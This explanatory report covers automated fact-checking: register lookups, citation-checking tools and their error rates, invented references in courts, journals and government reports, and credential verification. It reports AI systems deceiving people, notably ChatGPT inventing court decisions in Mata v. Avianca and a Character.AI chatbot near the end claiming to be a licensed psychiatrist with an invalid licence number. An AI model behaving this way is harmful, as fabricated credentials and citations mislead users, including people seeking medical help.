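# Automated checking of verifiable claims in online text: what it catches and what it misses

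## What automated claim checking is and the argument for it

Automated claim checking uses software to test whether statements in online text are true. The software picks out a statement, finds a record or document that bears on it, compares the two and reports the result. Some methods are old and simple, such as querying a register of licensed doctors. A more recent method uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search the web for evidence on almost any claim and write a verdict.

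Two invented posts show where such software works and where it finds little to flag. In the first, a man who signs himself "Dr" and gives a medical licence number claims that a herbal drink cures diabetes. The number isn't in the licensing board's public register, and a program that queries the register detects this at once. In the second, a cardiologist with a valid licence writes that eleven people in a trial died in the months after receiving a new vaccine. The trial report confirms the figure, but it also lists twelve deaths in the equally large placebo group, which the cardiologist leaves out. Every sentence in the post is true, yet readers come away believing that the vaccine kills people.

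Both posts are misinformation, which means false or misleading information, whatever its author intended. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to mislead. The cardiologist's post is disinformation if the placebo deaths were left out for that purpose, but we can't tell from the text alone.

The invented licence number is a low-effort falsehood, meaning a false claim whose author did nothing to make it pass a simple check. In careful deception, the author plans ahead so that the statements people are likely to check will pass. An honest error is a false claim that its author believes, and it can do as much damage as a lie.

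Comparing a statement with a record can show that the statement is false, but not why its author made it. A licence number that is missing from the register may come from an impostor or from a real doctor who mistyped a digit. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) likewise separates fact-checking, which it defines as assessing whether claims are true, from fake-news detection, which often also considers the author's intentions. Concluding that the author of a false statement is lying therefore always requires further evidence.

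### The steps of a check

The usual procedure is to find claims worth checking, retrieve evidence, compare the claim with the evidence, give a verdict and explain it. Guo and colleagues give the example of Donald Trump's claim in a 2020 US presidential debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back nothing. The fact-checking site PolitiFact put the gain under Trump at about 450,000 before the pandemic and the gain under Obama and Biden at 916,000, and rated the claim false. But the second figure depends on starting the count at the recovery from the Great Recession, and PolitiFact had to argue that this was the fairest comparison, a step that checking a licence number doesn't require. Checking a claim like Trump's can take a professional several hours or days.

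Automated claim checking applies only to verifiable claims, which are statements that some obtainable record or observation could show to be true or false. "I woke up at 7 am today" doesn't qualify because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" doesn't qualify because it is an opinion. Many systems also rank verifiable claims by how much the public would want to know whether they are true, since there isn't enough time or money to check them all.

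Retrieval comes in two forms. A lookup check compares the claim with one named record, such as a licensing register or a catalogue of publications. In an open-web check, a language model searches the web, chooses the evidence, and judges the claim against it. The open-web check covers far more claims, but its verdict depends on what the search finds.

The verdict is often weaker than "true" or "false". Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted", because most systems check only whether the claim agrees with their source, not whether the source is reliable. Some datasets add a label for claims on which the evidence is insufficient. When a claim fails the check, the system can mark it with a flag, either visible to readers or internal to the platform. The explanation matters because fact-checkers have to convince people of their reading of the evidence, and the word "false" alone is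 often not enough to do that.

### From task definition to language models

Researchers have worked on automating these steps since the early 2010s. In 2014 Vlachos and Riedel proposed treating fact-checking as a chain of language-processing tasks that identify claims, find evidence and produce a verdict. Their dataset held 106 statements. A year later Hassan and colleagues published 1,571 statements from US presidential debates, from which professionals had picked out the ones worth checking. Hassan's group later built ClaimBuster, which the survey *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes as a pipeline. A monitor collected documents, a spotter detected claims in them, a matcher looked for existing fact-checks of those claims, and a checker extracted evidence and judged the remaining claims.

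FEVER, a dataset made specifically for research with Wikipedia as the trusted source, followed in 2018. Some systems of those years judged a claim by its wording alone, without using evidence. Guo and colleagues object that this approach misses well-presented falsehoods, including machine-written ones. By the time of *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), retrieving evidence had become standard in the leading systems.

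Working fact-checkers mostly automated the search for claims and left the verdict to people. *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022) reports on a panel where several of them described their tools. Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking site, had a program that monitored the Twitter accounts of 400 politicians and alerted staff to factual statements. Its chief technology officer said the program cut monitoring time by 90%. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University, had built Squash, which transcribed a politician's speech on live video and displayed a matching fact-check on screen. Transcription errors hampered Squash, and it could not display a fact-check if nobody had yet checked the claim. The British organisation Full Fact and its Argentine counterpart Chequeado had gone somewhat further, with a tool that found statistics relevant to a claim.

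A user can paste any claim into a language model with search and get all the steps at once, from evidence to explanation, without needing an existing fact-check to match. Academic work has also moved toward covering the whole process. CheckThat!, a recurring research competition, began with the core steps of detection, retrieval and verification. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) added a final step, in which systems write the full fact-checking article with citations. Earlier evaluations by members of that team had found machine-written articles much worse than those by experts, mainly because they failed to build a coherent argument from the evidence.

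### The retreat from human fact-checking

The number of human fact-checking projects grew steadily until 2022, with much of the growth funded by the platforms, then barely changed for two years before falling in 2025. On 7 January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its partnerships with outside fact-checkers, starting in the United States. It would replace them with Community Notes, modeled on X's system, as the Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) reported. Users write the notes, and a note appears on a post if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful.

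Fact-checkers' funding also shrank. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of these, 45.3% reported lower revenue in 2025, 38.3% had cut full-time staff, and 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied on average 34.3% of an organisation's revenue, down from 45.5% the year before. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, also contributed to the decline by cutting media funding around the world.

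Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 10 fact-checking projects that opened in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing. That left 437 active on 1 June 2026, up from about 180 at the end of 2016 but about 6% below the 2024 peak of 464. This is a modest reversal of the earlier growth. The count may understate the loss, since a project that has dismissed half its staff still counts as one.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing the fact-checking programme there, with no date for the change. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, said that notes were not an adequate replacement, partly because the people who write them often rely on fact-checkers' work (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

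Some evidence suggests that the notes go to different posts from the ones fact-checkers choose. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as under the old US programme, and that its notes are still new. Both sides can be right, because the analysis covers only the posts one bureau chose to check and doesn't measure how many false posts of other kinds got a note.

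Many people now ask a chatbot whether a claim is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the Grok and Perplexity bots on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. According to Indicator, a publication on digital deception, "@grok is this true" was the most common single message to Grok in its first six months on the platform. Indicator also described a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who projected how much users would have contributed to Community Notes on X without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell short of the projection.

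Outside X, the habit is less common. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. About a third of those users, or roughly 3% of people, ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a source is.

In *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) ask why anyone would need fact-checkers if machines let everyone verify claims. The answer depends on what an automated check can establish.

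### The argument in three premises

The case for automated claim checking as a defence against misinformation, together with its main limit, comes down to three premises.

1. Some falsehoods are cheap to disprove.
2. A disproved falsehood is evidence about the rest of what its author says.
3. Careful deceivers and honestly mistaken people pass these checks, because much that misleads contains nothing a lookup can disprove.

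Disproving a claim cheaply takes more than a low price per query. A record must exist, be searchable by software, and be complete enough for a missing entry to count against the claim. The program must also match the entry to the right person. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, mentions AI-generated videos that use the likenesses of renowned doctors to promote fake treatments. Searching for such a doctor's name would find the real doctor's valid licence. Finally, falsehoods that a lookup can catch must be common enough online to justify the search.

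The argument for automated checking is strong on price. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, roughly estimates that a language model could decide whether a post needs a corrective note, and write one, for between one and ten cents. For a post with 10,000 readers, even ten cents is a thousandth of a cent per reader. The estimate assumes about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text) per post, a figure Forethought calls a very rough guess. It covers only the text that the model produces, so searching and reading the results would add to the cost. A query to a single register should cost less.

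The argument depends mostly on treating one false claim as a reason to doubt a person's other claims. The register shows that the man with the herbal drink doesn't have the licence he claims, but not that the drink fails to cure diabetes. The false licence claim is a reason to doubt the drink only if people who make one disprovable claim are more likely than others to mislead elsewhere, and if few failed checks are due to writing errors or outdated registers. How much suspicion is reasonable also depends on how common deceivers are in the group being checked.

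Forethought proposes a more demanding version of the idea, called reliability tracking. Software would collect a public figure's past statements, score a sample of them against primary sources and later events, and publish a rating. The sketch involves hundreds to tens of thousands of claims per person, and it allows for people who are reliable on one topic but consistently overpromise on another. The premise here is that a single claim can provide some of the same evidence, even across topics, so that checking a claim about a licence helps in judging a claim about a cure.

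**The premise about who passes** covers two groups. Careful deceivers have to know or guess which statements will be checked, and they have to be able to mislead with the rest, as the cardiologist could with a true number. Honest people who believe a false claim have no need to invent a licence or a source, so the parts of their posts that a register could test are usually correct. The premise can't hold for every honest error, since people also repeat in good faith falsehoods that a lookup would catch, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. It has to hold often enough that these two groups account for a large share of the misinformation people meet. That share could change, because an impostor who loses an audience over an invented licence number can copy a real one next time.

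## Which claims a lookup can settle

Software can disprove the herbal-drink seller's licence number in seconds because the claim meets four conditions. It is specific, since the number is either in the register or not. It points to one identifiable entry. An authority, the licensing board, keeps the register, and the register is complete because the board lists every licence it issues. If the seller had instead called himself "medically trained", the claim would have been too vague to check, because a first-aid course might be enough to make it true.

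It can be hard to identify the person or study a claim is about, even when the claim sounds exact. Two doctors can share a name, and a doctor who marries may practise under a different name from the one on the licence. Posts about science often mention a study without naming it, as in "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", an example from Struß and colleagues. A system has to find the paper before it can check the claim against it. One task in their competition gives systems such posts and a pool of papers, and scores the systems on how high they rank the right paper.

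### What a missing entry proves

An entry that agrees with the claim confirms it, and an entry that differs contradicts it, as when the licence number belongs to someone else. A missing entry is harder to interpret. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out the logic in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978). An airline's database lists only the flights that exist, so a traveller who finds no direct flight between two cities concludes that the airline doesn't offer one. This inference relies on what Reiter called the closed-world assumption, the rule that a simple statement P is treated as false if it doesn't follow from the database DB (from DB ⊬ P, infer ¬P). Without the assumption, the traveller could only say that the answer is unknown.

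A missing entry can safely be taken to show that a claim is false only if the register is complete, meaning that it contains every case of its kind. A licensing register comes close, because the entry is what makes someone licensed. Papers, however, are published before they are added to a catalogue, and some may never be added, so a paper's absence from a catalogue should be reported only as "no record".

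Even a complete register covers a limited place and period, so a list of current licences can't disprove that someone held one in 1990. Reiter also showed that the rule can lead to a contradiction when a database contains either/or information. Suppose a board announces that one of two partners in a clinic has lost their licence, without naming which. Neither "A lost the licence" nor "B lost the licence" follows from the announcement, so the rule treats both as false, which contradicts the announcement.

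A lookup can confirm a claim, contradict it or find no record of it. The more the source leaves out, the less suspicious a missing record is. Suppose a catalogue lists 99% of real papers, and one reference in 300 is invented. Among 30,000 references, 100 would be invented, and all of those would be missing from the catalogue. Of the 29,900 real ones, 299 would also be missing, so about three in four missing references would be real.

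### Six harder claims

The claims below are typical of online profiles and posts. Only the first can be disproved with public records.

| Claim | Where to look | Result if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Licensed physician in Pennsylvania" | The state's public licence search | Contradicted, if the name is certain |
| "Nutritionist" | Depends on the country; many have no compulsory register | No record |
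| "Studied at Oxford" | The university's student records, which aren't public | No record |
| "Former intelligence officer" | Personnel files, which agencies keep secret | No record |
| "Leading expert" | Nowhere, since no list defines the term | Not a verifiable claim |
| "Most doctors agree" | A representative survey, if one exists | No record |

Even the physician claim is complicated to check. Pennsylvania licenses medical doctors and osteopathic doctors through separate boards, so a search has to cover both. The claim is also ambiguous, because doctors at federal veterans' hospitals can work in Pennsylvania on another state's licence. Such a doctor could truthfully say they are a licensed physician in Pennsylvania but not appear in the state's register.

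Small changes in wording can decide whether a claim is checkable. British law reserves the title "dietitian" for people on a public register, but anyone can call themselves a nutritionist. "Studied at Oxford" could describe someone who took a summer course or left without a degree. The university could settle the claim "took a chemistry degree at Oxford in 2009", though it would normally want the graduate's consent first.

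The phrase "leading expert" often comes with details that a checker can test instead, such as a job title or a list of publications. "Most doctors agree" can't be looked up until someone specifies which doctors and what they agree on. A statement from a medical association wouldn't settle it, because it gives the association's position and not a count of its members' opinions.

### How well software detects verifiable claims

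A program that checks posts at scale first has to pick out the sentences that make a checkable claim, and it can't always do so from the wording alone. "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now" names two individuals and a concrete event, but Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters. The example comes from *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026), which tests whether background from Wikipedia helps.

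One system finds the names in a sentence and retrieves up to five Wikipedia extracts for each. It keeps the extract with the highest score, which is weighted 80% on similarity to the whole sentence and 20% on how well the article title matches the name. A language model condenses the extracts into a summary of about 150 words. A classifier then uses the sentence and the summary to label the sentence verifiable or not.

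Li and colleagues tested the system on two datasets labelled for verifiability. One test set has 251 tweets about COVID-19, and the other, from PoliClaim, has 816 sentences from political speeches and debates. On the tweets, the system reached 79.28% accuracy, compared with 76.10% for the winner of the 2022 competition that produced the data and 59.36% for labelling every tweet verifiable. On the political sentences, it reached 86.45%, compared with 86.27% for an earlier system and 63.85% for labelling every sentence verifiable.

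The second improvement is only one or two sentences out of 816, so Wikipedia added almost nothing there. One likely reason is that the system found names in 91.9% of the tweets but only 37.6% of the political sentences. The tested models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Most of the errors were tweets wrongly labelled verifiable. Without Wikipedia, Llama 3 made this mistake on 71 of the 251 tweets and missed 23 that were verifiable. With Wikipedia, it wrongly labelled 86 and missed 7. Opinions about real people were a common cause of the wrong labels, since an article about the president makes a tweet praising the president's policy look factual. These errors are tolerable when a lookup uses few resources, because searching a register for an opinion wastes a query but rarely produces a flag.

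A larger problem is that "verifiable" in these datasets means checkable in principle, which is looser than the four conditions. Li and colleagues call "I'm a nurse and Lindsey Graham got a vaccine before me" plausibly verifiable because Graham is a real US senator. But no lookup could settle the claim, because the nurse is anonymous and vaccination records are private. The share of sentences a lookup can settle must be smaller than the share these systems label verifiable, and the accuracy figures don't show by how much.

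### Checking a cited paper, step by step

References are far easier to check because they have a standard form and can be looked up in large public catalogues. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free tool that does this, and readers can follow a single check using its published formulas.

Someone might cite the survey of automated fact-checking by Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos with two typing errors, as "A survey on automted fact-checking" by Guo, Schlichtkrull and "Vlahos", 2021. The program first extracts the title, authors, year and journal from the reference. It then queries Crossref, which holds records of more than 140 million works that publishers have registered under a DOI (a permanent identifier for a document), and takes the three best candidates.

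To compare titles, the tool puts both in lower case, removes spaces and punctuation, and counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. This count is the Levenshtein distance, lev(a, b). Dividing by the length of the longer title gives a similarity score:

similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

After this clean-up, the correct title has 30 characters and the misspelt one differs by a single edit, so the similarity is 1 − 1/30, or 96.7%. Using a similarity score lets the check tolerate typing errors. This tolerance is necessary because studies from before the spread of chatbots found at least one inaccuracy in 25% to 54% of references.

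The tool matches author names more strictly. It checks whether each surname in the Crossref record appears in the reference. "Vlachos" doesn't, so the author score is two out of three, or 66.7%. When the title matches well but the authors don't, the tool calculates confidence by subtracting half the percentage of missing surnames from the title score: 96.7 − 0.5 × 33.3 = 80. It can then subtract 20 points for an author mismatch and another 10 to 20 for a surname that belongs to none of the real authors. One missing letter in a surname could therefore lower a genuine reference's score from 96.7 to between 40 and 50.

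If the program finds any such discrepancy, or the score is below 70, it queries two more catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If all three catalogues list at least two of the same authors, the program restores ten points to the reference's score. The year could also cause a mismatch, since the survey came out as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022.

Other programs weigh the fields differently. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a score that gives the title a weight of 0.6 and the authors and year 0.2 each. On that scale, a reference with the right title and year but invented authors would still score 80 out of 100. A good rule has to consider how many fields are wrong, because an honest mistake usually affects only one. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that an analysis of 100 invented references in papers from NeurIPS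 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, found several wrong fields in every one.

The incompleteness of the catalogues matters in the last step, the decision. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), includes an AI-generated reference to a paper on single-session mental health treatment. The reference names three psychologists who have published together and places the paper in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, pages 351 to 378. Its DOI begins like that journal's DOIs but does not resolve.

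A failed Crossref search shows only that Crossref has no record of a cited article. The journal's own archive can settle whether it published the article, because a volume's table of contents lists everything in that volume. Naddaf and Quill describe the same order for the references they checked by hand: they followed the DOI, searched the web, and then looked in the cited journal's archive. This method works less well for small regional journals, whose archives may be hard to find or read.

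### How often tools flag real references

Treating "no record" as "invented" can inflate the count of invented citations, as one paper's correction shows. In January 2026, İlter's first version reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing document. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) replaced that figure with 0.14%.

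Most of the original "phantoms" were errors made by the program. It read the references from PDF files, where spaces disappear and text runs together, and it often copied extra characters onto the end of valid DOIs. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter traced 731 of the 939 supposed phantoms to entries in the papers' source files. Of those, 652 led to the work cited, and none was a fabrication.

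For the second version, İlter read the references from the source files and counted a reference as "not found" if every search ran and found nothing similar, or "not checked" if a search failed or the entry was too short. A title counted as a match if it was at least 85% similar and each important word had a close counterpart, since the titles of different studies can differ by a single word. This left 326 doubtful references for manual review. Thirteen were invented, out of 9,012 references that could be checked, and another 19 were real works that none of the catalogues listed.

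The program was poor at identifying fabricated references. Only five of the 49 references it marked as likely fabrications were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. Two carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so following the identifier would have seemed to confirm them.

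In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checking tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong details to works that nobody could trace.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
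| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The lowest false-positive rate here is 28%, and the tool that achieved it missed almost half the problems. At that rate, a paper with 50 sound references would get about 14 false flags. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. HalRef is built for one conference's paper format, which may explain some of its errors. The figures are good evidence that these tools can't be relied on alone, but weak evidence about which is best.

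Larger screenings that ended with human checks support the same conclusion. Naddaf and Quill's team at Nature checked the 100 most suspicious papers from a commercial tool's analysis of more than 4,000 publications. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 papers, found that all the flagged references in 22 were to genuine publications, and couldn't decide on 13. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, began with 464 candidates and kept 30 after deliberately cautious manual checks.

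A study's results also depend on how it scores "no record". The pipeline in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* classes every citation it can't match as invented, which raises the number of invented citations it reports. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, treats "could not verify" as "valid" when it calculates detection rates, so a cautious tool looks worse on that measure than one that guesses.

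### Invented references in court filings

The best-known invented references are court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case is in a database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in 2025.

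By 23 November 2026, the database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds the cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker reached a combined total of 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

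The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The 117 logged by 23 November put the fourth quarter on pace for about 200, although late additions will probably raise that. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

These are counts of what courts noticed. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. An allegation from the other side isn't enough. A fake citation that nobody looked up doesn't appear. The counts also don't give a rate, because they don't include the number of filings that courts received.

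Anyone can now look up a citation in seconds. The non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks published the guide, offers developers a service that checks citations automatically. It compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its own collection and flags those it can't find.

### Invented references in scientific papers

The share of biomedical papers with fabricated references was still rising at the start of 2026. Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million papers and published the results in The Lancet. They found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In total, they found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were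 fake, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found much larger numbers with a different method. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. Some real references had always failed to match, at a fairly stable rate until late 2022. They took that rate as the normal level of error and attributed the later excess to language models, without trying to decide which individual references were invented. This is a sensible way to handle an incomplete catalogue, because gaps that stay the same size don't affect the excess.

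By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Assuming the August level held until December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references in these collections for 2025.

For PubMed Central alone, the estimate is 8,140 in August 2025, about twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years of papers from the same archive. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study could detect. The Lancet audit checked only references that came with an identifier, so it missed invented references without one. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the identifier's record didn't match and the title was in none of the databases. Its total is therefore almost certainly too low, but the audit didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed, only how many of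 its flags were correct, as Practical Neurology noted.

The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high or too low. If authors have cited more blog posts, software and other uncatalogued material since 2022, some of the excess consists of real sources, although the researchers tried to filter these out. They also accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so they could have missed invented references that other authors had copied. They found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only as citations in other papers.

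Something similar can happen in law when a judge writing about a fake case repeats its citation in a real decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a notice that the legal database Lexis is adding to such decisions to warn readers of unverifiable citations.

Studies of single fields also show a rise in invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* found that the number of references confirmed as invented at the main American conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

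Studies disagree about whether a few careless authors account for most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that they do not, since most of the growth was in papers where only a small share of references failed to match. But in İlter's sample of 50 papers, two papers contained 11 of the 13 invented references. Zhao's study deserves more weight because it is larger, and a sample of 50 can easily include two unusual papers.

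Existing review stops only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained. Neither process was designed to look up every reference, so these figures mostly reflect a lack of checking.

### Invented references in government reports

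For government reports, there are individual cases but no comparable rates. *Invisible Trust Markers* (McIntosh, 2026) repeats a tally by Rachel George that includes 26 wrong footnotes in 2025 reports from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, six fabricated citations in a draft South African policy on AI, and a White House health report that cited nonexistent studies. Some of the ENISA footnotes may be ordinary errors rather than inventions. Government reports often cite web pages and internal documents, which no catalogue covers completely, so a program would return "no record" for many of their genuine sources.

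### Real references that don't support the claim

Suppose a post states that software detects 99% of lies online and cites the survey by Guo and colleagues, this time without typing errors. The survey contains no such finding, but the reference passes the check because its title, authors, year and journal all match the catalogue. The program does not examine the sentence that cites the survey.

According to Zhao and colleagues, real citations attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented citations and harder to detect. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists seven misrepresented cases and ten fabricated ones. Hicks writes that Free Law Project's lookup doesn't test whether a case supports the point it's cited for, and recommends reading the case carefully to check that.

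A lookup can also show whether a journal has retracted a paper and, with more work, whether a higher court has overturned a decision. Naddaf and Quill mention a French tool, bibCheck, that checks whether a cited work exists and whether it has been retracted. Free Law Project is building a free service to flag overturned cases.

A lookup cannot settle whether a paper supports a claim, because no register lists the statements each paper supports. The checker has to obtain the full text, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim, and if so, whether only for some patients or under some conditions. Language models can attempt this, but it requires interpretation, and two careful readers may disagree about the result.

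## False credentials

Checking whether someone holds a licence takes far less interpretation than checking whether a paper supports a claim. Licensing boards publish registers so that patients and employers can see who is licensed, and anyone checking a post can use them too.

Credentials also influence how readers judge everything else a person says. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported an experiment in which students read identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on atomic submarines, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. More students moved towards an article's position when it was attributed to a trustworthy source, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. The man with the herbal drink may gain the same advantage by putting "Dr" in front of his name, even if his claims about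 the drink stay the same.

### A licence check, step by step

Suppose an account in the name of Dr Anna Reed, an invented doctor, gives advice on skin cancer and describes her as a Pennsylvania physician with a six-digit licence number. A program first extracts the name, profession, place and number. The title "Dr" alone wouldn't identify her as a physician, since dentists and people with doctorates in history also use it.

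The profession and the place determine which register to search. If the profile gave no place, the program would need the registers of every country and, in the United States, of every state. Finding no match in only some of them would leave the claim unresolved.

The program then searches for the number, and it must also compare the name on the entry. If the board has issued 100,000 of the million possible six-digit numbers, one invented number in ten belongs to a real doctor, and a program that checked only whether the number exists would accept it. Honest mistakes can also match the wrong entry. A doctor who mistypes the last digit will probably give a colleague's number if the board issues numbers in sequence.

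For that reason the program should also search by name before it flags anything.

| Search by number | Search by name | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Reed | Anna Reed, same entry | The licence exists, though the account may not be hers |
| Another doctor, or nobody | Anna Reed, under a different number | A typing error, or an impostor using a real doctor's name |
| Another doctor | Nobody | An invented or borrowed number, or a changed name |
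| Nobody | Nobody | An invented licence, or a changed name combined with a typing error |

Only the last two rows justify a flag, and the third needs a closer look. If the number belongs to an Anna Miller, she may have married and changed her name since she registered. Nicknames, middle names and different spellings of foreign names also cause mismatches. A program can accept looser matches to avoid flagging these people, but it will then also confirm more impostors who share part of a doctor's name.

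Many profiles give no registration number, so the program can search only by name. A large register may list several doctors called Anna Reed, and finding one of them shows only that the claim could be true.

The program also has to check an entry's status, which can be active, expired or suspended. The British register of doctors includes people who are registered but hold no licence to practise, often because they work abroad or have stopped seeing patients. A program that checked only the name would confirm them as practising doctors. An expired entry could belong to a doctor who forgot to renew last week, or to one who retired ten years ago and truthfully writes "I was a physician for thirty years". The program therefore needs to compare the dates in the entry with the tense of the claim.

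Unprotected titles such as "nutritionist" can't be checked this way. Protection also varies by country. Anyone in Britain may use the title "psychologist", for example, but American states generally restrict it, so a program needs a list of protected titles for each country.

A register can meet all these conditions and still not let software search it. Many boards offer only a search page designed for people, and some add a CAPTCHA to block programs. The US government publishes a directory of health-care providers that programs can query for free, but providers enter their own licence details, so a listing doesn't prove that they hold a licence. A program can use the directory to find the right state board, but the licence still has to be checked with the board. Without machine access, a platform has to either pay staff to search by hand or obtain a copy of the register, which starts to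 go out of date at once.

### Degrees

Degrees have no public register, but employers can check them through central services such as Hedd in Britain and the National Student Clearinghouse in the United States, usually for a fee. Hedd also requires the graduate's consent. These services suit a platform that asks its users for proof, but a reader who doubts a degree claimed in a post can't use them. China's official student-records service avoids the consent problem by letting graduates generate a code and share it with anyone who wants to confirm the degree online.

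It is often easier to check the university than the degree. Governments and accreditors publish lists of the institutions they recognise, and a British "university" missing from the British list has no power to award degrees. Checking these lists catches many diploma mills, businesses that sell degrees without teaching. Asking the institution to confirm a degree wouldn't catch them, because a mill can confirm every degree it has sold. The lists have gaps, mainly for foreign universities and those that have closed or merged.

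### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

The best-documented false licence number of 2026 came from a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users design characters and talk to them. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the service's owner, Character Technologies, for the unlawful practice of medicine. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes what one of the department's investigators found.

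The investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether the assessment could show if medication would help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

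The chatbot said Emilie had attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and held full registration in Britain as a specialist in psychiatry. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, the chatbot claimed a licence there too and gave the number PS306189, which isn't valid for practising medicine in the state. The prefix alone was reason for doubt, because Pennsylvania gives PS numbers to psychologists and MD numbers to medical doctors.

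The number was the only part of the chatbot's claimed career that a lookup could check quickly. The British register is public, but searching it for "Emilie" without a surname wouldn't identify a particular doctor, and Imperial doesn't publish its graduates' records. The chatbot gave the number only in a private conversation, in response to a direct question. A program that scanned public profiles would have found the words "Doctor of psychiatry" but no number to look up. Only the company could check what its characters told users, and by 17 April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

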